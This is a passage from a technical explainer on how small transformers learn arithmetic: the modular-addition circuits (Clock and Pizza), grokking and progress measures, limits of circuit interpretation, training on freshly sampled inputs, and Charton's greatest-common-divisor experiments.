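Weights can look like sines and cosines without the network using them that way, so Nanda and colleagues tested this with *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what depended on it. They split the network's scores for all 12,769 possible sums into waves, much as a sound can be split into pure tones. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harming the network's performance.

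They found the same inside the network. The neurons' combined activity has 512 dimensions, and the circuit should need only ten of them, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping just those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy.

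This is better evidence than a swap test with a fitted transformation, because trigonometry fixes the form of the computation and the researchers chose only a few frequencies. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the neuron layer computes, but not how its simple cut-offs produce it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) checked the explanation against a list of formal requirements and confirmed that it meets them, though it does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

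### The circuit before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for the circuit earlier in training, before it had any visible effect. They used two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network shifts to the circuit.

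In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training set, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which showed that the circuit was forming. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had presumably outweighed the circuit's output on unseen sums. The sum of squared weights fell gradually in the second phase and steeply in the third, as expected if the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation.

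The sudden rise in accuracy followed thousands of epochs of gradual change. But the researchers could not have used their measures to predict when the jump would happen, only to explain it afterwards, because the measures depend on frequencies read from the finished network.

A learned rule can also replace stored answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team at the University of Maryland trained a simple network on modular arithmetic problems, some of them labelled with wrong answers. At first the network learned the wrong answers too, but after grokking it gave the correct answers even to those problems.

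### Clock and Pizza

The angle-adding method multiplies cos(*wa*) by cos(*wb*). Attention makes such multiplication possible because it scales information from one position by weights that depend on others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some transformers with ordinary attention on addition modulo 59, and others with attention fixed at a constant value to remove this source of multiplication. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly. They called the angle-adding method the Clock and found a different method, which they called the Pizza, in networks with constant attention.

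The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all equal 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and that of the third in the direction of 8, directly opposite. Every pair that sums to 4 has its midpoint on this line, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the face like a pizza. The network has to treat both ends of a line alike. For that it needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute with their cut-offs. The midpoint lies at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, and the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* doubles this to *w*(*a* + *b*). The scores for a candidate *c* are

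Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the method fails. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs get very low scores. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2, so the answer depends mostly on the frequency-2 circle. With both circles, the right answer scores 1.12 and no wrong answer scores more than 0.36.

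Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles. A constant-attention network with only one circle got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. An ordinary-attention network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula also accounted for over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

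When the researchers varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some may have used both, and many used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some put the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers could not work out how these networks added. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition, so how often they appear may depend on the training set-up and how strictly one defines a circle.

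### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, then modulo 91 it can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only 10 is in both groups. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to candidates that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention.

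Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They looked at the signals entering the first layer of neurons, where the two methods should differ most, and found networks with ordinary attention almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention. Even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock, the signals for one frequency formed the flat disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

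The evidence that the networks share an early step is strong, but it is less clear that this makes their algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues' two networks behaved differently when they lost circles, and if we treat them as identical, we cannot predict which one will fail on nearly opposite numbers. The proof in the later paper also assumes that each neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. This assumption excludes the Clock from the start, so the conclusion depends on how closely trained networks fit it. An account based on circular waves also does not obviously cover the networks that had no circles.

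### Similar features without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in a method with no neurons, layers or gradient descent. They started from a *kernel machine*, which answers a new question by combining the answers to all the training examples, giving more weight to examples that are more similar to the question. The measure of similarity is fixed in an ordinary kernel machine, but their version adjusts it in rounds. In each round, it fits the training examples, calculates which combinations of inputs affect its predictions most, and rescales the inputs to emphasise those combinations in the next fit.

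Every fit reproduces the training answers exactly, so the training loss is zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, a grid that records how the two inputs interact was developing stripes, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Modular addition has the same structure, because adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. The stripes became more regular almost steadily while the test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss revealed similar hidden progress in Nanda's network.

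Mallinar and colleagues then gave ordinary kernel machines inputs already transformed by a random striped grid, and the machines generalised without any rounds of adjustment. The transformation also helped neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table. Networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while those with the usual inputs had not done so after 3,000. The link to the trigonometric circuit is partly proved. A kernel machine for modular subtraction with suitable striped features and the full table is mathematically equivalent to the Fourier method, the general form of the Clock, but for partial tables this is only a conjecture.

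This method has no weights to decay between rounds, so weight decay cannot be clearing away a memorised table. The delay comes from learning suitable features, as Kumar and Mohamadi and their colleagues proposed for neural networks. Weight decay can still matter in neural networks, since some in Mallinar and colleagues' own experiments grokked only with it.

### Recovering a hidden entry

A kernel machine can do modular addition once it has the right features, so a system can sometimes answer by similarity and still follow a rule. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task where similarity between the raw inputs gives the wrong answer. A row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The rule can be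 written as a table with eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells.

Gray hid one entry by leaving out of the loss every cell where that pattern occurred. Suppose the pattern is 101, whose correct output is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell are 001, 111 and 100, and all of them give 1. The three that differ in two cells give 0, and the one that differs in all three gives 1. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights that a similarity method gives to patterns at these distances, the total vote for the right answer is

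−3*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ − *w*₃.

This can never be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proved similar results for several standard methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees.

The transformer gets indirect information about the hidden entry because it predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next. A wrong value for the hidden pattern leads to errors in later cells that do count towards the loss. Gray checked that two steps are enough to determine the missing values. In the main version, the network passes on its predicted probabilities, so the gradient from a later error can reach the earlier prediction. Gray also tried rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 before passing them on, and training on single steps. Those comparisons used a different rule, which depends on five cells and has 32 patterns, eight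 of them hidden.

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| XOR, each of the eight patterns hidden in turn, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, the six patterns with no success at 50 epochs, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule, probabilities passed on | 10 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, rounded predictions passed on | 1 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, single steps | 0 of 10 |

An XOR run counted as a success if the network got the hidden pattern right at least 70% of the time. With short training, most runs failed. The eight successes were four of the ten runs for 010 and four of the ten for 101, and Gray did not train those two patterns for longer. With longer training, four of the other six patterns succeeded in every run, but 000 succeeded in only three runs of ten and 111 in four. Accuracy on the hidden pattern usually stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the visible cells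 right. Before that, its predictions were probably too noisy for a wrong hidden value to stand out.

The result disproves the claim that a transformer can only answer by similarity to the raw examples it has seen. But the title overstates the finding, because the training data did determine the missing entry. Seven of the eight entries were directly visible, only two possible tables fit those seven, and the later cells determine which is right. The network also changes which inputs count as similar. A random forest predicted the hidden output with 94–100% accuracy from the network's final-layer activity, but scored zero when given the raw inputs.

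Gray also extracted a formula from two fully successful networks and presents it as proof that they compute XOR. But the formula has eight adjustable terms, enough to reproduce any table with eight entries, so it describes the networks' outputs correctly but is little evidence of how they produce them.

A second experiment gave weaker results. Gray trained transformers on chains of two operations on whole numbers, such as XOR followed by OR, and left out one of the 49 possible pairs, so the networks saw both operations but never in that combination. Average accuracy on the missing pair was 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair. Similarity methods did much worse, scoring at most 18.2%. A simple program that built a table for each operation from the training examples and then tried every combination scored over 99% on the pairs Gray lists. The training examples therefore contained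 enough information to solve those pairs, but the transformers often failed to use it.

### What reading a circuit can and cannot establish

Reading the weights of a network that adds modulo 113 shows how it gets its answers, and therefore which sums will fail first if it loses a frequency. Checking whether the answers are right doesn't require reading the weights, because anyone can test all 12,769 sums. Reading them matters more on tasks too large to test in full, because an argument from the weights can cover every input, while a test on random inputs estimates how often the network is right on inputs like those.

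Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 102 proof strategies to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Running a network on every input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. The main obstacle to short proofs was small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. Each one is harmless, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, and over many steps these allowances add up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be informative.

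Most circuit studies identify some components, show that these reproduce the network's behaviour on a set of inputs, and conclude without proof that they are the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows why that does not follow. In small networks, it found several different circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits in trained language models too, more often when the model was unsure of its answer. Its conclusions about the same neurons were also completely different depending on whether the researchers disabled them by setting their activity to zero or by replacing it with activity from another input.

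Circuit studies can also miss components that their inputs rarely use. If part of an adder matters only for long carries, removing it might not visibly reduce performance on random sums. The remaining circuit would then look like a complete explanation of addition but fail on 9,999 + 1. Ablation studies therefore need rare and difficult inputs, as ordinary tests do.

Modular addition is also an unusually easy case. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of this work. Nanda later called it an important proof of concept but said that people often overrate it. He said its techniques are specific to modular addition and "not very useful on real models", and that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. The researchers who analysed the small network still did not understand some of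 its details.

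## How training on fresh random inputs works

A network that groks modular addition trains on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, so it can memorise them. If a computer can generate unlimited problems, researchers can instead draw new inputs at every step. Memorising examples then no longer helps the network, provided the inputs are actually new, but learning a shortcut still can.

### The procedure

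The program that draws the inputs and works out their correct outputs is the *sampler*. Training is a short loop:

```
start with random weights
repeat:
    draw a batch of inputs at random
    compute the correct output for each input
    run the network on the batch and record the loss
    take a gradient step to lower that loss
    discard the batch
```

Fresh sampling requires a program that already computes the right answers, or a way to build a problem around a known answer. Researchers use it mostly to study how networks learn, since they don't need a network for tasks like addition that existing programs already do.

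### Why the gradient is right on average

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the sampler draws input *x*, and ℓ(*w*, *x*) the loss on that input when the network has weights *w*. The *expected loss* is the average over everything the sampler could draw:

*L*(*w*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) ℓ(*w*, *x*).

Its gradient is the same average of the gradients for single inputs:

∇*L*(*w*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) ∇ℓ(*w*, *x*).

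A randomly drawn input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) and gradient ∇ℓ(*w*, *x*), so the average gradient over all possible draws is exactly the sum above. The gradient from one fresh example is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, meaning that it is usually wrong but its errors average to zero. The average gradient over a batch of *B* examples is also unbiased, and its typical error is smaller by a factor of √*B*.

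Suppose there are four equally likely inputs. Three push a weight up by 1 and the fourth pushes it down by 2, so the average push is +0.25. With fresh random draws, the average push approaches this figure over many steps. But if a fixed training set happens to contain just one of the upward inputs and the downward one, its average push is −0.5, and further epochs don't correct this because they reuse the same two inputs.

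*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction. Training on random draws from a fixed set, with replacement, lowers the average loss on that set, while training on draws from the full distribution lowers the expected loss. A single pass through a large fixed set can be treated as either until the set runs out, so ordinary training uses a form of fresh sampling in its first epoch, but not once it starts repeating examples.

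This is why storing examples is no longer an effective way to lower the loss. Storing the answer for an input *x* lowers the expected loss only through that input's term in the sum, which has weight *p*(*x*). If there are 10¹² equally likely inputs, a perfect memory of 600 million past examples would help with at most 0.06% of future ones. If those examples were a fixed training set, the same memory would bring the training loss to zero.

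But an unbiased gradient does not by itself determine where training ends up. For a loss shaped like a single bowl, the paper shows that the excess expected loss falls in proportion to 1/*k* after *k* steps, given suitable step sizes. A neural network's loss is not shaped this simply, so training can still spend a long time on a plateau or arrive at a shortcut, even when its steps are right on average.

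### Every new batch is a test

The loss on a fresh batch, measured before the gradient step, is also a test score, because the weights do not yet depend on that batch. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train for one epoch* (2024) makes the same point about training that uses each example once. This no longer holds in a second epoch, because the weights already depend on the examples.

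*Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) proposed an earlier form of testing on each example before training on it. The method tests on each held-out example, then adds it to the training set, and the paper showed that the resulting estimate is in many ways as good as one from an ordinary held-out set. The method reruns the learning algorithm after each addition, whereas training on fresh inputs takes only one more gradient step.

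If a network's true accuracy is 99%, the accuracy measured on a single batch of 256 examples is typically off by 0.6 percentage points. Averaging over the last thousand batches cuts this error to about 0.02 points, but the average covers a thousand slightly different networks, not just the final one. To measure the final network, one can stop training and test it on as many new inputs as one likes.

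In ordinary training, a gap between training and test loss suggests that the network is memorising. The drawback of fresh sampling is that it removes this signal. As long as inputs rarely repeat, the two losses match whatever the network has learned, so their agreement is not evidence that it has learned a rule rather than a shortcut.

### Fresh and reused pictures

How much difference does reuse make? Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared identical networks that took the same number of steps, one on reused data and one on fresh data. They split the first network's test error into two parts:

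error with reused data = error with fresh data + the gap between them.

If the gap is small, we can explain why networks generalise from a fixed training set by explaining how fast they learn from unlimited fresh data.

To get enough pictures for the comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues took 6 million from an image generator trained on CIFAR10, the set of small photographs used in the random-label experiment, and labelled them with a network that was 98.5% accurate. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 pictures for up to 100 epochs, and the other on up to 5 million pictures, using each picture once. They then measured each copy's *soft error*, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen designs, the two copies' soft errors on unseen pictures were often within 3% of each other, although one copy had trained on 100 times as many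 different pictures.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture. A fully connected network can be built to represent everything the convolutional one can, and more. Both fitted the 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did better on unseen ones. The usual explanation is that gradient descent somehow leads the convolutional network to a better solution among the many that fit. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this network also learned faster from fresh pictures, by about enough to account for its advantage. Larger fixed sets helped mainly because they took longer to fit, which gave the network more time to improve.

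This is good evidence about image classifiers of that period, but it does not carry over to small arithmetic datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each comparison once the network with reused data got 99% of its training pictures right. Grokking happens after that point, so their comparisons exclude it. They also found larger gaps when the training set was small, and when they did not randomly crop and flip the pictures. Even simple linear regression can produce a large gap. The networks matched on soft error but not on test loss, which diverged drastically because the network with reused data kept growing more confident, including when it was wrong. In arithmetic the gap can reverse, with networks learning from repeated examples what they fail to learn from fresh ones.

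### When a fresh input is a new one

A sampler that draws at random will sometimes draw the same input twice. Among *n* draws there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and if all *N* inputs are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/*N*. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

*n*²/(2*N*).

The first repeat typically comes after about 1.25 × √*N* draws, or 1.25 million when *N* is 10¹². After that, repeats stay rare as long as *n* is much smaller than *N*. The table gives figures for a billion draws.

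| Task | Possible inputs | Share of them drawn | Draws that repeat an earlier input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | all | nearly all |
| Five-digit addition | 10¹⁰ | 9.5% | 48 million |
| Two whole numbers up to a million | 10¹² | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| Eight-digit addition | 10¹⁶ | 0.00001% | 50 |

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, used the third of these problem spaces. They report about 500,000 repeated pairs in roughly a billion, as the formula predicts, and no pair that came up three times. The last claim is probably a mistake, since *n*³/(6*N*²) gives an expected 167 triples. For a task such as multiplication, where order doesn't affect the answer, one might also count *a* × *b* and *b* × *a* as the same problem, which doubles the repeats to about a million. Either way, 99.9% of the draws are new.

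Addition modulo 113 is at the other extreme. The chance that a given sum is still missing after *n* draws is about e^(−*n*/*N*), so 12,769 draws leave 37% of the table unseen. The expected number of draws needed to see every sum is

*N*(ln *N* + 0.577) ≈ 128,000,

or 500 batches of 256. From then on, "fresh" sampling is just repeated training on the full table. The loss on each batch is still an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but a lookup table would bring it to zero. To find out whether a network generalises on such a small task, researchers have to keep some of the table away from the sampler, as the grokking experiments did.

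The same thing can happen in a small part of a large problem space. Suppose a sampler first picks a length from one to eight digits, then draws two numbers of that length. An eighth of its output is one-digit sums, and there are only 100 of those. A billion draws would repeat each of them about 1.25 million times, while the eight-digit sums would hardly repeat. The network could then memorise the short sums but would need another method for the long ones, and the overall loss would not show that it was using both.

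When inputs seldom repeat, a network's limited capacity is a second obstacle to storing the answers. Some of Charton and Kempe's transformers had 35 million weights and trained on 600 million examples. In one task, the network multiplied two numbers modulo 67. Each answer contains about 6.1 bits of information, so 600 million answers contain about 3.6 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the highest of the capacity estimates, the network could store 126 million bits, or about 3.5% of the answers. In another task, it had to find the largest number that divides both inputs. Those answers are more predictable, because the answer is 1 for about 61% of random pairs, but they still total 1.4 billion bits, 11 times the capacity. Both totals exclude the information needed to tell the inputs apart. In practice, the network would store far less than its capacity, because filling it takes many repeats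 of each example.

### How much a high score guarantees

Fresh sampling lowers the average loss over the sampler's distribution, and that average can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Take any class of inputs that the sampler draws with probability *q*. If *e* is the overall error rate, then

*e* = *q* × (error on the class) + (1 − *q*) × (error on everything else).

The second term cannot be negative, so

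error on the class ≤ *e*/*q*,

or 1 if *e*/*q* is larger than that. No better limit follows from *e* alone, because all of the network's mistakes may fall in that one class. For a network with 99.99% accuracy, *e* is 1 in 10,000. A class that makes up a tenth of the inputs can then have an error rate of at most 0.1%, and one that makes up a thousandth can have 10%. On any class rarer than 1 in 10,000, the network could be wrong every time.

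The overall error is only an estimate. If a network answers 10,000 random questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), so the bound has to use that figure.

The gradient splits in the same proportions as the error:

∇*L* = *q* × (gradient for the class) + (1 − *q*) × (gradient for everything else).

An unbiased gradient therefore gives rare inputs the same small weight as the sampler does. For example, in eight-digit sums like 99,999,999 + 1, the units produce a carry that runs through all seven of the other columns. Each of those columns sums to 9 with probability 0.1 and the units carry with probability 0.45, so *q* is 0.1⁷ × 0.45, or 4.5 in 100 million. A billion fresh examples contain about 45 such sums. With batches of 256, one appears about every 87,000 steps, alongside 255 other examples.

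The network may still get such sums right if it learns a method from the common short carries that works at any distance. But that method and the five-column shortcut give almost the same training loss and almost the same score on a test of random sums. Drawing more examples from the same sampler does not change *q*. Researchers can raise *q* by making the sampler produce more long carries, or they can avoid the bound by testing long carries separately.

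### Sudden learning without repeats

Networks can improve suddenly even when they have had no answers to memorise. A sudden improvement is therefore not enough to show that a network has stopped relying on memorised answers, as happens in grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition with new numbers at every step. Training and test loss coincided throughout and fell in a series of bumps, each matching a sudden improvement on one of the six digits of the answer. When they trained on 700 fixed sums instead, the training loss fell first and the test loss dropped sharply much later.

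The results were similar on two other tasks. In one, the network was given random tokens containing a repeated stretch and had to predict the second occurrence. In the other, it had to pick out the only number above 9 in a list. On both tasks, training and test loss fell together in a single sharp drop when the data was new at every step. With 512 fixed examples, the two losses separated and the test loss dropped late.

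Nanda and Lieberum conclude that grokking occurs when limited data delays a sudden change that would happen anyway, and training includes weight decay or something similar. The results on the three tasks fit this well, though the researchers chose the dataset sizes to produce grokking, finding the figure of 700 by trial and error. With much less data a network only memorises, and some tasks may have no dataset size that leads to delayed generalisation. On addition modulo 401, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised from 5% or 10% of the table and generalised at once from 20%. The addition network also grokked only imperfectly, as its test loss levelled off at 0.2 while its training loss was 0.00000003.

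Nanda and Lieberum speculate that learning is sudden when a circuit has parts that are useless without each other. Predicting a repeated sequence, for example, requires one attention component to record which token came before each position and another to use that record to find the earlier copy. While both are weak, improving either one hardly helps, so the gradients are small. As one part improves, the gradient for the other grows.

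The loss can plateau and then drop suddenly even in a model with two weights, a single target and nothing to memorise. Suppose the model outputs *a* × *b*, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². Each gradient step changes *a* in proportion to *b*(1 − *ab*), and *b* in proportion to *a*(1 − *ab*), so each weight grows slowly while the other is small. If both start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, the loss takes about 350 steps to fall by 19%, then only 220 more to fall to 1% of its starting value. If both start at 0.0001, the first stage takes about 810 steps and the second still takes 220.

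Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a harder case called *sparse parity*. The input is a row of random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s at a few secret positions, which the network has to find, is odd or even. With 3 secret positions among 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two positions right and one wrong predicts the label no better than chance, so there seems to be no signal for gradient descent to follow.

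Many kinds of network learned the task from fresh batches. In most of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. In a million runs, none finished much sooner than was typical, which suggests that the networks were not searching at random, since a random search would sometimes get lucky early. The time needed also depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples the sampler drew.

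Barak and colleagues traced the learning to a small signal in the gradient. In a simple example, there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. A single neuron starts with all its weights at 1, and the loss rewards outputs that agree with the label. Averaged over the 32 possible inputs, the first gradient step raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The neuron cannot compute the label by itself, but its gradient already shows which inputs matter. For *k* secret positions among *n*, the signal shrinks roughly as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), so distinguishing it from noise takes about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. During the plateau, the network amplifies this signal step by step. The researchers could see this progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values, even though the error had not improved.

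In the smallest of these experiments, the inputs are not really fresh, because ten bits allow only 1,024 different inputs and a long run repeats each of them many times. The plateau and the drop also appeared with fifty bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs and practically none repeat. When Barak and colleagues used small fixed samples with weight decay, the networks fitted the sample first and generalised later, as in grokking. A plateau is not inevitable even on this task, since two of their network designs improved steadily from the start.

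*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines a one-layer transformer trained to copy the first of 16 numbers, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every step used 256 new sequences from more than 10¹⁹ possible ones, so the network could not memorise them. During the plateau, it soon copied the first number correctly but repeated the same token through much of the rest of its answer. Meanwhile, its attention gradually shifted towards the right positions, well before the loss dropped.

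They then tested whether attention was the bottleneck by changing it directly. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they started a new network with attention already trained, the plateau almost disappeared. Starting with the other parts already trained made little difference. This is stronger evidence than a measure that rises before the drop, because changing the attention changed the length of the plateau.

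Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions on other tasks too. In multi-digit addition, the network got the leading 0 or 1 right during the plateau but failed on the other digits. So a network that has stored no examples may still give only partly correct answers for much of its training.

The length of a plateau can also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained transformers to multiply by a matrix with mostly zero entries, and each sudden drop in loss came from learning one row. Networks with different random seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times, and longer inputs made the plateaus longer. If a network still does no better than guessing when training stops, it may have needed a longer run or a different seed.

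## What networks learn from fresh numbers in two arithmetic tasks

In two studies of whole-number arithmetic with fresh inputs, researchers compared the networks' answers with the correct ones and found errors so regular that simple arithmetic predicts most of them. This let the researchers work out almost completely what the networks had learned without examining their weights.

### Greatest common divisors

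The greatest common divisor (GCD) of 30 and 45 is 15, the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers to find it, using new pairs drawn uniformly from the numbers up to a million. (Charton and Kempe later used the same task to study repeated examples.)

The networks receive the numbers as digits in a chosen base. In base 2, the places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 12 is 1100. In base 1000, a number below a million has at most two digits, each with 1,000 possible values.

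After every 300,000 training pairs, Charton tested the network on two sets of 100,000 new pairs. One set came from the same sampler as the training pairs. The other had about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. On this set, the score was the number of GCDs the network got right. The second test matters because most random pairs have small GCDs, and only one pair in 16,000 has a GCD of 100.

In base 10, the best network got 84.7% of random pairs right, but it correctly predicted only 13 of the 100 GCDs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. A bigger network did not help. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3% on random pairs, and a 24-layer one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

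Charton summed up the answers in three rules, which describe what the network does and are not a method for finding GCDs:

1. The network gives the same answer to nearly all pairs that have the same GCD.
2. It is right only when the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base. In base 10, these GCDs are 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 multiplied by 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number from that list that divides the GCD.

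In base 10, a network therefore answers 5 for 30 and 45, whose GCD is 15. In base 2, the list contains only powers of 2. The GCD of 7 and 14 is 7, and the only power of 2 that divides 7 is 1, so the network answers 1.

The list contains the divisors that show in a number's last digits. In base 10, the last digit is enough to test for 2, 5 and 10, and the last two digits are enough for 4 and 25. Divisibility by 3 depends on every digit, so the last few are not enough. In base 2, the network only has to count the zeros at the end of each number. For example, 8 and 12 are written 1000 and 1100, which end in three and two zeros. The smaller count is two, which gives 2² = 4, the correct greatest common divisor. But 7 and 14 are written 111 and 1110, so the smaller count is zero, which gives 2⁰ = 1 instead of 7.

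### Deriving the accuracy

The three rules also explain why the score was 84.7%. Two large random numbers have GCD *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²). The network is right when *k* is a product of powers of 2 and 5, so its accuracy should be the sum of these probabilities over all such *k*:

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …) = 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24 = 84.4%.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term, 1/*k*², for each product. The same calculation works for other bases:

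| Base | Primes that divide it | Calculated accuracy | Measured accuracy | GCDs right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 9 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The measured figures are the best of six runs, which may be why several are slightly above the calculated ones. Charton's appendix gives theoretical accuracies of 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, but its formula combines the primes incorrectly. The direct sum fits the results much better.

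The network for base 31 did hardly better than a program that always answers 1, which would score 60.8%. The network for base 420 answers nearly all random pairs correctly, but it fails whenever 11 divides both numbers. Only one pair in 121 is like this, which is rare enough that the *e*/*q* bound allows the network to fail on all of them.

### Primes that arrive late

The networks learned their lists in steps. In base 30, one network soon predicted 17 GCDs correctly. It then learned 25 and its multiples around epoch 50, 8 and its multiples around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660. An epoch here is 300,000 new pairs, not a pass through a fixed set. The three rules held throughout training.

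With large bases, some networks eventually learned GCDs beyond the divisors of the base. In one run with base 1000, the network had the usual 13 GCDs right after 84 epochs, and then its loss stayed flat for about 100 more. Its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 was 0.2% at epoch 188 and 93% five epochs later, after only about 100,000 more such pairs. By epoch 220, it had also learned the products of 3 with the numbers already on its list, which brought the total to 22. The rules still described its answers once 3 was added to the list.

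Charton calls this grokking, although the network had no fixed training set to overfit. The network learned the primes roughly in order of size, as their frequency would suggest. A prime *p* divides both numbers in one random pair in *p*², or 11% of pairs for 3, 2% for 7 and 0.01% for 97. When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common, a network using base 1000 learned 11 before 3.

### Changing the mix of training pairs

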